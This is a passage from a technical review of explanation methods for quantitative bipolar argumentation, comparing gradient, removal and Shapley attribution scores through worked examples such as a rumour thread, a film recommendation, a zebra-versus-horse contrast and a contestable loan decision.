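Reply F influences the post only through D. Suppose F's base score rises by 0.01. Its attackers take away three quarters of this, so F's strength rises by 0.0025. D has a base score of 0.5 and no other attackers, so its strength falls by 0.00125. The attack on A falls by the same 0.00125. Because the support for A is stronger than the attack, A gains 1 − τ = 0.5 times this amount, so its strength rises by 0.000625. Dividing by 0.01 gives F's score:

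0.25 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.0625.

C supports A directly and has no attackers, so its score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, where 0.25 is the strength of the other supporter, B. The score of D is −0.5 × (1 − 0.125) = −0.4375. The full results are:

| Reply | Score | Strength of A if the reply's base score were 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3750 | 0.40625 | −0.18750 |
| B | 0.1250 | 0.53125 | −0.06250 |
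| F | 0.0625 | 0.56250 | −0.03125 |
| G | −0.0625 | 0.62500 | +0.03125 |
| H | −0.0625 | 0.62500 | +0.03125 |
| E | −0.1250 | 0.65625 | +0.06250 |
| D | −0.4375 | 0.81250 | +0.21875 |

D has the most influence of any reply, although the system rejected its conclusion. Without C, the post would fall below 0.5 and count as a rumour. The table leaves out the base score of the post itself, A, which is 0.5 by default. Its derivative is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125, almost twice the size of D's score, so this default has more influence than any of the replies.

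The scores are correct for this graph, but they also reproduce its weaknesses. C offers no evidence for the number of hostages, yet it has the largest positive score. H is only an insult, but it has the same score as G because the graph records both simply as attacks on F. The scores at least let a reader notice that the system treats an insult as an objection.

The backward pass used to train neural networks starts at the topic argument and computes all the scores at once. Yin and colleagues prove that its running time is linear in the number of arguments. But the pass also has to visit every link, so it takes longer when most arguments attack or support most of the others. In a thread, each reply has only one link, so the running time stays linear in the number of arguments.

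Saturation can occur in argument graphs too. Yin and colleagues also scored a graph of 48 arguments about whether to investigate an online transaction for fraud. One argument is that the case has all the elements of fraud. The arguments that support it have raised its strength to 0.999999985, so its own base score hardly matters and its attribution is only 0.000000015.

### When a single path links two arguments

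A gradient normally describes only small changes. But Yin and colleagues argue that their scores also hold for large changes when exactly one path of links leads from an argument to the topic argument. They state several properties for this case:

- **Sign.** The score is positive or zero if the path contains an even number of attacks, and negative or zero if it contains an odd number. F reaches A through two attacks, so its score is positive. G needs three, so its score is negative.
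- **Constant score.** The score stays the same whatever the argument's own base score is.
- **Completeness.** Setting the argument's base score to 0 changes the topic argument's strength by exactly −τ times the score. For C this is −0.5 × 0.375 = −0.1875, as in the table.

Two further properties follow from completeness. If the product of base score and score has the same size for two arguments, setting either base score to 0 changes the topic argument's strength by the same amount. If the product is larger in size for one of them, setting that argument's base score to 0 causes the larger change. An argument with no path to the topic argument always has a score of zero.

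These properties depend on linearity. As long as the same side, attackers or supporters, stays ahead, an argument's strength is a linear function of its base score and of the strength of any one attacker or supporter. Along a single path, these functions combine into another linear function. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the gradient stays constant and predicts the effect of large changes exactly.

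Completeness has a narrower meaning here than for integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to a difference in output. Each reply's product, base score times score, correctly predicts what happens to A's strength when that base score falls to 0 and the others stay fixed. But the products do not divide A's strength among the replies. In the rumour example they add up to −0.0625 over all seven replies, although A ended up 0.09375 above its base score.

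### When several paths do

When there are several paths, the chain rule adds up their contributions. The total is still the correct derivative, but the properties above can fail because a base score may be multiplied by itself.

Suppose X supports both Y and Z, which both support A, and all base scores are 0.5. If x is the base score of X, the strength of A is

σ(A) = 1 − 0.125 · (1 − x)².

At x = 0.5 the strength is 0.96875 and the score is 0.125. Under completeness, the strength would fall by 0.0625 if x became 0, but it actually falls by 0.09375. The score underestimates X's effect because Y and Z partly duplicate each other when both are strong. As x falls, both weaken and each makes more of a difference.

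Even the sign can mislead. In another example from Yin and colleagues, X supports three arguments with base scores of 0, so each of them takes on the strength x. Two of them support A and the third attacks it. With a base score of 0.1 for A, the result is

σ(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 · x · (1 − x).

The strength of A rises until x reaches 0.5 and then falls, so the gradient score is +0.18 at x = 0.4 and −0.18 at x = 0.6. Lowering x from 0.6 to 0 reduces the strength of A from 0.316 to 0.1, even though the negative score at 0.6 suggests that removing X would strengthen A.

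Completeness can hold even when an argument reaches the topic argument by several paths. In the paper's first example graph, one argument has two such paths, and each contributes −0.125 to its score of −0.25. Lowering its base score from 0.5 to 0 raises the topic argument's strength from 0.375 to 0.5, exactly as completeness predicts. One path ends in an attack on the topic argument and the other in a support. DF-QuAD subtracts the attack from the support, so the two effects add rather than multiply.

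Yin and colleagues call the failures "a feature, not a bug", because a faithful score has to follow the semantics, and the semantics guarantees little about such cases. This is a fair defence of the score as a description of small changes. However, the score isn't a reliable guide to what would happen without an argument when there are several paths. The rumour example can't show this problem, because each reply answers only one post and so has only one path to A.

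### Ties between attack and support

DF-QuAD has another complication that can break the properties even on a single path. "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free", and strengths never jump, but their slopes can. Each unit of extra support raises the strength by the base score τ when the attack is stronger and by 1 − τ when the support is stronger, so the slope jumps where the two are equal unless τ is 0.5.

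Suppose post A had a base score of 0.8 instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged. Its strength would then depend on the base score of C as follows:

| Base score of C | Support minus attack | Strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1875 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | +0.1875 | 0.8375 |

At a base score of 0.25, support and attack are tied. The slope is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 below the tie and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 above it. Because the left and right derivatives differ at the tie, the limit in the definition doesn't exist there.

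The tie also matters when C has its original base score of 0.5. The score there is 0.15, so if completeness held, A would lose 0.075 when C's base score fell to 0. A actually loses 0.1875, because the fall crosses the tie and the slope becomes four times as steep. Only one path leads from C to A, so the paper's claims that the score is constant and complete on a single path are too strong. They are sure to hold only if no argument on the path crosses a tie, or if every argument that does has a base score of 0.5. The two comparisons between arguments need the same condition. The rule about the sign still holds, because τ and 1 − τ are never negative.

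The switch between DF-QuAD's two cases is not differentiable at a tie, which the paper overlooks. Its proof that the score always exists treats DF-QuAD as differentiable because it consists of differentiable functions. Its formula for direct attackers and supporters assigns every tie to one of the two cases, and the proof of that formula covers only increases in the attacker's or supporter's strength. Kampik and colleagues also list the part of DF-QuAD with this switch as differentiable, so their proof that the gradient is locally faithful doesn't cover ties.

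At the tie in the table, the paper's formulas give C a score of 0.15, which is the effect of raising its base score. They give F a score of 0.25 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.1, but this is the effect of lowering F. Raising F weakens D, so the support then exceeds the attack, and the slope there is only 0.025. Ranking the two scores would therefore compare the effect of raising C with that of lowering F.

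Exact ties are rare when base scores come from detailed measurements, but common in small graphs with default values. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to the difference between two topic arguments, such as why an animal is a zebra rather than a horse. In its opening example, being a herbivore counts for "horse" and having stripes counts against it, with equal strength. All base scores are 0.5, so the derivative is the same for an increase and a decrease despite the tie. If "horse" had a base score of 0.7, its derivative with respect to "stripes" would be −0.7 for an increase and −0.3 for a decrease.

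The quadratic energy semantics is smoother and removes the jump. It subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths and, for small differences, changes the base score roughly in proportion to the square of the difference. At a tie, the derivative is therefore zero for every attacker and supporter, even though strengthening any of them would change the outcome. Baehrens and colleagues had the same problem at the centre of their middle cluster.

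With DF-QuAD, an analyst can report separate scores for an increase and a decrease. The analyst can also easily check a large change directly, because recomputing all the strengths takes only one forward pass.

### The film recommendation

In their second case study, Yin and colleagues explain a film recommendation. An earlier system had turned reviews of *The Post* into a graph in which the film has a base score of 0.79. Acting and directing support the film, writing attacks it, and two actors support the acting. DF-QuAD gives the film a strength of 0.848, and the scores are:

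| Argument | Base score | Score | Change in the film's strength if the base score were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.16 | 0.176 | −0.0282 |
| Second actor | 0.07 | 0.159 | −0.0111 |
| First actor | 0.05 | 0.156 | −0.0078 |
| Directing | 0.05 | 0.156 | −0.0078 |
| Writing | 0.02 | −0.210 | +0.0042 |

Yin and colleagues' conclusion that acting is the most important feature of the film is true if importance means the effect of the present base scores, given in the last column. Writing has the smallest present effect because the reviewers criticised it only slightly. But its score is the largest in absolute size, so stronger criticism of the writing would do more damage than an equal loss of praise for the acting.

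Once the base score of writing exceeds the film's combined support of 0.295, writing's gradient score changes from −0.21 to −0.79, so further increases lower the film's strength more steeply. If the base score rose to 0.5, the film's strength would fall to 0.628, whereas a constant gradient score of −0.21 predicts 0.747.

Yin and colleagues compare their scores with the verbal explanations that the graphs already allowed, and argue that only the scores show how much each argument matters. Both case studies are illustrations without users, so they do not show whether the scores help readers understand a rumour verdict or a recommendation. Yin and colleagues call them a "first proof of concept" and leave experiments on making the explanations friendlier to people for future work.

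## Do gradients, removal and Shapley values agree about an argument?

A gradient gives the effect of a slightly different base score. Someone reading a debate may instead want to know how strong the topic argument would be without a particular reply, or how much of the change in its strength that reply accounts for. Kampik and colleagues compare four ways to score an argument's contribution:

- Removal is the topic argument's strength now minus its strength after the argument and all its links are deleted.
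- Intrinsic removal is the same difference, but computed after cutting every link into the argument, so that the argument acts with its base score alone.
- The Shapley value is the argument's average effect on the topic argument over all orders in which the other arguments can join the graph.
- The gradient is the derivative of the topic argument's strength with respect to the argument's base score.

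Take again their example in which c supports b, b attacks the topic argument a, and all base scores are 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, b has a strength of 0.75, and a falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The scores are:

| Score | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

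In the Shapley calculation, b lowers the strength of a by 0.25 if it joins before c and by 0.375 if it joins after c, for an average of 0.3125. If c joins before b, it does not change the strength of a because it has nothing to support yet.

The gradient gives b and c the same score, although removing b has three times the effect of removing c. Setting b's base score to 0 has less effect than removing b, because c still raises b's strength to 0.5. The strength of a is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 when b is removed.

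### The film again

Kampik and colleagues also apply the four scores to the film recommendation, where the other arguments raised the film's strength 0.0577 above its base score:

| Argument | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.0514 | 0.0319 | 0.0447 | 0.176 |
| Second actor | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0058 | 0.159 |
| First actor | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0041 | 0.156 |
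| Directing | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0112 | 0.156 |
| Writing | −0.0042 | −0.0042 | −0.0081 | −0.210 |

All four scores have the same sign for each argument because each argument has only one path to the film, and the number of attacks on that path determines the sign.

The rankings differ. Directing and the first actor have equal base scores, and removing either one has the same effect. But the Shapley value for directing is almost three times that for the first actor, because an actor adds nothing until acting is in the graph. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.0577. The removal scores add up to 0.0740 and the intrinsic removal scores to 0.0544.

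The Shapley value also takes far more computation, as it does for features. For the fraud graph of 48 arguments, the exact formula sums over about 140 trillion subsets.

### Which score keeps which promise

Kampik and colleagues turn the expectations behind these scores into principles:

- Directionality: an argument with no path to the topic argument has a score of zero.
- Contribution existence: if the topic argument's strength differs from its base score, at least one other argument has a non-zero score. In the quantitative version, the scores add up to the whole difference.
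- Local faithfulness, much as for classifiers: the sign of a non-zero score gives the effect of slightly raising the argument's base score.
- Counterfactuality: the score is positive if removing the argument weakens the topic argument, negative if removal strengthens it, and zero if removal changes nothing.

They checked each principle under five gradual semantics. Two of these add up the strengths of attackers and supporters (quadratic energy and an Euler-based rule), two multiply as DF-QuAD does, and one counts only the strongest attacker and supporter. The table gives the number of semantics under which a score satisfies the principle in every graph without cycles:

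| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contribution existence | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Scores add up to the whole change | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Local faithfulness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Counterfactuality | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removal, the Shapley value and the gradient each satisfy one principle that no other score does. Two of these results are true almost by definition, since counterfactuality describes removal and local faithfulness describes a derivative. The gradient's count of five also excludes ties, where the derivative does not always exist in three of the semantics.

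The methods differ on contribution existence. Suppose two arguments with strength 1 attack a topic argument with a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the topic argument's strength falls to 0. Removing either attacker changes nothing, because the other one is enough, and both gradients are zero for the same reason. Only the Shapley value gives each attacker a nonzero score, −0.25. Redundant features cause the same problem when explaining classifiers.

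Under the quadratic energy semantics, removal scores and gradients can become too small to be useful without reaching zero. If ten arguments with strength 1 support a topic argument with a base score of 0.5, its strength rises to 0.995. Each supporter has a Shapley value of 0.0495, a removal score of 0.0011 and a gradient of 0.0010. A reader who saw only removal scores or gradients might conclude that the supporters hardly matter.

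The choice of semantics can affect a score as much as the choice of method. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim about AI and jobs with a base score of 0.5, an attacker of strength 0.9 and supporters of strength 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule. (The paper also reports 0.62 for a fourth semantics, but the formula for that semantics gives 0.35.) The attacker's removal score is −0.45 under DF-QuAD and −0.17 under quadratic energy.

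### When no score can satisfy both principles

Kampik and colleagues show with one small graph that local faithfulness and counterfactuality can conflict. Argument e supports three arguments whose base scores are 0. One of them, b, supports the topic argument a, and the other two, c and d, attack it. With a base score of x for e and 0.5 for a, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The arguments b, c and d each have a strength of x.
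2. The support for a is x, and the combined attack is 1 − (1 − x)², which is larger by x(1 − x).
3. The strength of a is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 · x(1 − x).

At x = 0.5, a has a strength of 0.375. Without e, the arguments b, c and d have no strength, so a returns to 0.5. Counterfactuality therefore requires a negative score for e. But a small increase in x also strengthens a, because 0.375 is the lowest value that a can have in this graph. A negative score would therefore violate local faithfulness, so no score satisfies both principles.

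The scores at three values of x are:

| Base score of e | Strength of a | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.420 | −0.080 | −0.043 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.083 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.420 | −0.080 | −0.093 | +0.3 |

The last row shows the conflict most clearly. Raising e from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the strength of a from 0.42 to 0.455, but deleting e increases it to 0.5. The gradient and the removal score are both correct, but the positive gradient does not mean that the presence of e strengthens a.

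Such reversals can't happen in a graph where raising an argument's base score always moves any given other argument in the same direction. Kampik and colleagues conjecture that the gradient there is faithful over the whole range of base scores, and that a zero gradient means no effect at all. As stated, the conjecture is false for quadratic energy, because the gradient is zero at ties. For example, if one attacker and one supporter are tied and all three base scores are 0.5, the supporter's gradient is zero, but raising its base score to 1 increases the topic argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.6.

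### Arguments that act together

Separate scores can also mislead about a group of arguments, such as everything one person said in a debate. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends the scores to sets of arguments. In one example, two arguments each have a negative removal score, but their joint score is positive because removing both weakens the topic argument.

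DF-QuAD can produce the same reversal. Suppose d and f, each with a strength of 0.5, support an argument X with a base score of 0. X supports three more arguments with base scores of 0. Two of these support the topic argument, which has a base score of 0.5, and the third attacks it. If X has strength y, the topic argument has strength 0.5 + 0.5 · y(1 − y). This is 0.5 without d and f, 0.625 with only one of them and 0.594 with both. Removing just one of them raises the topic argument's strength by 0.031, but removing both lowers it by 0.094.

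Naudot and colleagues define the gradient score of a set of arguments as the largest gradient of any member. This identifies the most effective single argument to strengthen, and combining two sets whose scores have the same sign can't reverse that sign. But the score doesn't measure the set's combined effect.

### Why one argument is stronger than another

In their September 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Yin and colleagues explain why one option won rather than another by scoring each argument for both options and subtracting one score from the other. This is the same idea as taking the gradient of the difference between two tokens' scores in a language model.

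In the zebra and horse example, the observations "has stripes" and "is a herbivore" both support "zebra". "Is a herbivore" also supports "horse", but "has stripes" attacks it. With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives "zebra" a strength of 0.875 and "horse" a strength of 0.5.

The gradients for "zebra" are 0.25 for each observation, because each one adds less when the other is already present. The gradients for "horse" are −0.5 for stripes and 0.5 for herbivore. The contrast scores for zebra over horse are therefore 0.25 − (−0.5) = 0.75 for stripes and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for herbivore. The other methods give:

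| Method | Stripes | Herbivore | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Removal | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.375 |

The difference in strength between "zebra" and "horse" is 0.375, which only the Shapley values match. All three methods identify stripes as the reason for choosing "zebra" over "horse". They give "herbivore" a negative score because, although it supports both animals, it adds more strength to "horse", which has no other support. For "zebra" over "tiger", "herbivore" is the reason and stripes get the negative score.

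Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is the only way to combine two attributions that meets three conditions, provided that unconnected arguments get scores of zero:

- Swapping the two options reverses the sign.
- If an argument has no influence on the second option, its contrast score equals its ordinary score for the first.
- The contrast between zebra and horse equals the contrast between zebra and tiger plus the contrast between tiger and horse.

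We still have to choose between gradients, removal and Shapley values, which differ in much the same ways as before. Only removal always predicts whether deleting an argument will widen or narrow the gap, while the effect of a small change in the argument's base score is always predicted only by the gradient. In one counterexample, the gradient and the Shapley value both give an argument a contrast score of +0.125, yet deleting it widens the gap from 0.344 to 0.375.

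Only the Shapley values account for the whole gap in strength between two options, after a correction for any influence the options have on each other. A medical example shows why this correction is needed. In a simplified graph that no clinician has validated, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, diagnoses support or attack treatments, and treatments attack one another. Antiviral therapy has a strength of 0.356 and antibiotic therapy 0.237, a gap of 0.119. The Shapley contrasts of the other arguments add up to 0.112, and the two treatments' attacks on each other account for the remaining 0.007.

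The contrast also changes which arguments look important. Asthma counts against both treatments, so its contrast score is close to zero. A raised white blood cell count has little effect on the score for the antiviral but raises the score for antibiotics, so it is the strongest argument among the symptoms against choosing the antiviral.

### A test for bias

Yin and colleagues also used gradient contrasts to look for a bias they planted in a classifier. They took records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. They relabelled about 70% of the African-American defendants in the low category as medium and about 70% of those in the medium category as high. Then they trained a small neural network on the new labels and treated it as an argument graph, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks or supports.

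For one African-American defendant rated medium, race had a gradient score of −0.0175, the smallest in absolute size of the eight features. Its contrast score for medium over low was 0.2764, the largest. The planted bias probably explains the difference. It pushes some people from low to medium and others from medium to high, so its effects on "medium" partly cancel. Across 141 such cases, the average rank of race was 5.16 by gradient score and 2.62 by contrast score.

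This is good evidence that a contrast between two classes can show an effect that a score for a single class misses. But the 141 cases were those in which changing race alone switched the prediction from medium to low, so race was already known to matter to the comparison being tested. Changing race and rerunning the network had revealed the bias without any attribution. The argument graph isn't essential either, since one can directly compute the gradient of the difference between two of the network's outputs.

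### Impact measures for attacks

Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, compare removal and Shapley scores in graphs that contain only attacks. Their removal measure first cuts the attacks on the argument, as intrinsic removal does. Their Shapley measure works differently from that of Kampik and colleagues:

1. For each argument, divide its loss of strength among the direct attacks on it, using Shapley values.
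2. For each path to the topic argument, multiply the shares along the path.
3. Add the products for paths with an even number of attacks and subtract those for paths with an odd number.

This resembles the chain rule, but uses a share of the actual loss in place of each derivative. It goes through only the subsets of each argument's direct attackers, which usually takes less computation than going through the subsets of the whole graph.

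The removal and Shapley measures give different results when a semantics counts only the strongest attacker. Suppose an argument's strength is 1/(1 + m), where m is the strength of its strongest attacker, and two unattacked arguments attack the topic argument. The topic argument's strength is 1/2 whether one or both attackers are present. The removal measure therefore gives each attacker an impact of zero, while the Shapley measure gives each −0.25. In a larger example from the paper, a pair of arguments has an impact of zero by the removal measure and −0.056 by the Shapley measure.

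The Shapley measure also defines a set's impact as the sum of its members' impacts, which makes the set's score easy to explain. Al Anaissy and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out joint effects. Two negative impacts can never add up to a positive one, so such a score would not show the reversal that Naudot and colleagues found.

### Graphs with cycles

Most of this work excludes cycles because the strengths may never converge, although real debates contain cycles whenever two claims attack each other. If two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other under DF-QuAD, both strengths keep alternating between 1 and 0. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) covers only graphs without cycles for this reason, and Kampik and colleagues leave the principles for cyclic graphs to future work.

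Rapberger and colleagues give a condition under which the strengths converge even in graphs with cycles, and Alfano and colleagues propose a new semantics that they prove converges on some classes of these graphs. The measures of Al Anaissy and colleagues also apply to cycles. Under a semantics that sets an argument's strength to 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths), an argument whose only attacker is itself settles at a strength of 0.618. Its impact on itself is −0.382 by removal and −0.276 by the Shapley measure, which adds up the effects of longer and longer paths around the loop.

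Gradients can work in the same way if the strengths converge. Suppose a and b attack each other and both have base scores of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, both strengths settle at 1/3. The direct effect of b's base score on a is −1/3 per unit, and each further trip around the loop adds a quarter of the previous effect, for a total gradient of −4/9. Even in this simple graph, the gradient no longer predicts large changes exactly. It predicts that a would gain 0.222 if b's base score fell to 0, but the actual gain is 0.167.

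Yin and colleagues write that a continuous version of the semantics, in which strengths change gradually instead of in steps, has solved the convergence problem in all known cases. The resulting strengths may still have no gradient. When both base scores are 1, the two arguments that attack each other, a and b, settle at 0.5 each. If b's base score is even slightly below 1, a settles at 1 and b at 0. The strength of a therefore jumps when b's base score reaches 1, so it has no derivative with respect to that score there.

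## Can gradient scores help someone contest or change an outcome?

An applicant whose loan a bank has refused usually wants to know what would have to change. In *CE-QArg*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) give the example of a bank that decides with an argument graph. Under DF-QuAD, it approves a loan if the argument for approval has a strength of at least 0.5:

| Argument | Link | Base score | Strength |
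|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | – | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| High salary | Supports approval | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| High risk of layoffs | Attacks high salary | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Poor credit score | Attacks approval | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Many late payments | Supports poor credit score | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The applicant could dispute a base score, such as the one for the risk of layoffs. They could also dispute a link, for example by accepting that their credit score is poor but arguing that it should count for less.

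### Scores for links

To express such objections, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link, meaning an attack or support, a weight between 0 and 1. The semantics multiplies the strength of the attacker or supporter by this weight before combining it with the others. A weight of 1 leaves the link unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it. A link's gradient score is the derivative of the topic argument's strength with respect to the link's weight, just as an argument's gradient score is the derivative with respect to its base score.

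If w is the weight of the attack from the poor credit score, the strength of approval is 0.5 − 0.5 · (0.76w − 0.09). The link's score is therefore −0.5 × 0.76 = −0.38. For the attack from layoffs on salary, the chain rule gives a score of −0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.105.

A year earlier, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments’ Strength*, had scored links by their Shapley values, averaging each link's effect over all orders in which the links can join the graph. The two kinds of score for the loan are:

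| Link | Gradient | Shapley value | Strength of approval without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor credit score attacks approval | −0.380 | −0.3400 | 0.545 |
| Layoffs attack salary | −0.105 | −0.0525 | 0.270 |
| Late payments support poor credit score | −0.080 | −0.0400 | 0.245 |
| Salary supports approval | +0.045 | +0.0975 | 0.120 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.335, the difference between approval's strength and its base score. The gradients don't add up to this difference, but here they exactly predict the effect of removing any one link, because each link has a weight of 1 and a linear effect. The salary link has a small gradient because the risk of layoffs has already reduced the salary argument to 0.09. Its Shapley value is higher because, in half of the orders in which links are added, it comes before the attack from layoffs.

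Gradients take much less computation than Shapley values, as with scores for arguments. Yin and colleagues estimated the Shapley values for the fraud graph's 47 links from 1,000 random samples per link.

Link scores can separate the effects that one argument has by different routes. In another example from *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, ChatGPT supplied arguments about whether children easily learn foreign languages. One objection, that children lack the cognitive maturity, attacks the claim directly, with a Shapley value of −0.108, and also attacks an argument that supports the claim. Both routes harm the claim, since the second weakens a supporter. Yin and colleagues add the two scores along the second route, get +0.088, and conclude that this route makes a positive contribution. That conclusion is misleading, as the sum is positive only because it includes the supporter's own contribution.

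### Reaching a desired strength

Yin and colleagues use the gradient scores in a search for weights that give the topic argument a desired strength:

1. Raise each weight by 0.00001 in turn and recompute the topic argument's strength, to estimate the link's gradient score.
2. Change every weight by its score times a step size, adding if the topic argument should become stronger and subtracting if it should become weaker.
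3. Set any weight that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit.
4. Stop if the strength is within 0.01 of the target. Otherwise repeat, up to 1,000 times.

If this fails, the search starts again from different weights. For the loan, with a target of 0.5, two steps of size 1 and one of size 0.2 are enough:

| Step | Credit attack | Layoffs attack | Late payments support | Salary support | Strength of approval |
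|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.506 |

The search isn't designed to find the smallest or simplest change. Lowering only the weight of the credit attack to 0.12 would also give approval a strength of 0.5, with a smaller total change.

The search reached the target in every graph tested. The first set were random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, 100 graphs of each size, tested under three semantics. The search rarely took more than one attempt and never more than four, and it finished in less than 1.5 seconds on average. The graphs in the second set were layered like neural networks and had up to 904 links. The slowest group in this set took 12.5 seconds on average.

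This shows that the search works on easy targets. The target was always midway between the lowest and highest strengths the weights allow, so a solution always existed. In the first set, about 13% of the graphs should by chance have no link into the topic argument, which leaves nothing to search for. All the graphs were synthetic, with random base scores and weights.

It is also unclear who has the right to change a weight. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a film recommender, a weight can represent how much the user cares about acting or writing, so the user is entitled to correct it. A loan applicant, however, can't decide how much a bank should care about credit scores. New weights also affect other cases, so a user who corrects one film's rating changes the ratings of others. Yin and colleagues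 leave the problem of making several such corrections at once to future work.

### Which strengths are possible?

Yin and colleagues prove that the topic argument is strongest when all supports have weight 1 and all attacks have weight 0. It is weakest when its direct attacks have weight 1 and its direct supports have weight 0, while all other supports stay at 1 and all other attacks at 0 to make its attackers as strong as possible. Every strength in between is also possible, because the strength changes continuously with the weights. For the loan, the range is 0.12 to 0.65.

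Checking this range first can prevent a search that cannot succeed. The paper's opening example is a user who thinks that a film with a strength of 0.827 should have 0.3. The semantics in this example adds each supporter's strength times its weight to the film's log-odds and subtracts the same product for each attacker. Acting (0.168) and themes (0.125) support the film, and writing (0.020) attacks it. Changing the weights can therefore lower the log-odds by at most 0.313, from 1.564 to 1.251. This corresponds to a strength of 0.777, so no choice of weights can produce the 0.3 the user wants.

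### Changing base scores instead

*CE-QArg* keeps the links fixed and searches for new base scores that give the topic argument the desired strength. These scores are called a counterfactual explanation because they describe a case where the outcome would have been different.

For the loan, no single base score can bring approval:

| Change | Strength of approval |
|---|---|
| Poor credit score from 0.6 to 0 | 0.345 |
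| Approval from 0.5 to 1 | 0.330 |
| High salary from 0.3 to 1 | 0.270 |
| Risk of layoffs from 0.7 to 0 | 0.270 |
| Late payments from 0.4 to 0 | 0.245 |

The argument about the poor credit score has a strength of 0.4 even with a base score of 0, because the late payments still support it. An applicant who saw only the attribution scores might try to improve only their credit score and be refused again.

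If a graph has no cycles and every base score may change, a solution always exists under any semantics in which an argument keeps its base score when its attackers and supporters have no strength. One can set the topic argument's base score to the desired strength and all other base scores to 0. Yin and colleagues call this the trivial counterfactual, and it is useless as advice because it amounts to ignoring all the evidence. Their algorithm looks for solutions that change the base scores less, using one measure to choose the direction in which each score should move and another to choose how far.

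Some base scores also can't change, such as the one for late payments already on record. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user state which arguments may change. The goal is a desired order of strengths, such as "accept" above "reject", and the best explanation reaches it with the smallest total change in base scores.

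The loan can still be approved even if only salary and the risk of layoffs may change. Setting high salary to 0.8 and layoffs to 0.05 gives the salary argument a strength of 0.76, equal to that of the poor credit score, and raises approval to 0.5. The gradient scores for high salary and layoffs, +0.15 and −0.15, predict a rise of only 0.17, about half of the actual 0.335, because they don't account for a higher salary counting more when the job is secure.

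### When the search fails

Kampik and colleagues prove that no solution exists if two arguments are in the wrong order and no changeable argument has a path to either of them. They also prove, for DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and an Euler-based semantics, that the order of two arguments with the same attackers and supporters can't be reversed unless at least one of the two is changeable.

To search for solutions, they add up how far each pair of arguments is from the desired order and use gradients to reduce the total. For a single pair in the wrong order, this means following the gradient of the difference between two strengths, which is the contrast score of Yin and colleagues. They tested the search on layered graphs under DF-QuAD, 100 for each structure, with the arguments of the last layer to be put in order:

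| Arguments per layer | Only first layer may change | Only middle layers may change | All may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The one failure in the last column disappeared with more iterations. For the other failures, the experiment doesn't show whether the search missed a solution or none existed. Saturation probably explains the first column. An argument with 32 incoming links has about 16 attackers. If each has strength 0.5, their combined attack is 1 − 0.5¹⁶ = 0.99998. Strengthening one attacker by 0.1 raises this by only 0.000003, so the first layer has almost no influence on the last.

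A search can also follow correct gradients in the wrong direction. Take the graph in which e supports b, c and d, where b supports the topic argument a, and c and d attack it. Let b have a base score of 0.2, c and d 0, and a 0.5. If e has base score x, the strength of a is

σ(a) = 0.6 − 0.6x + 0.5x².

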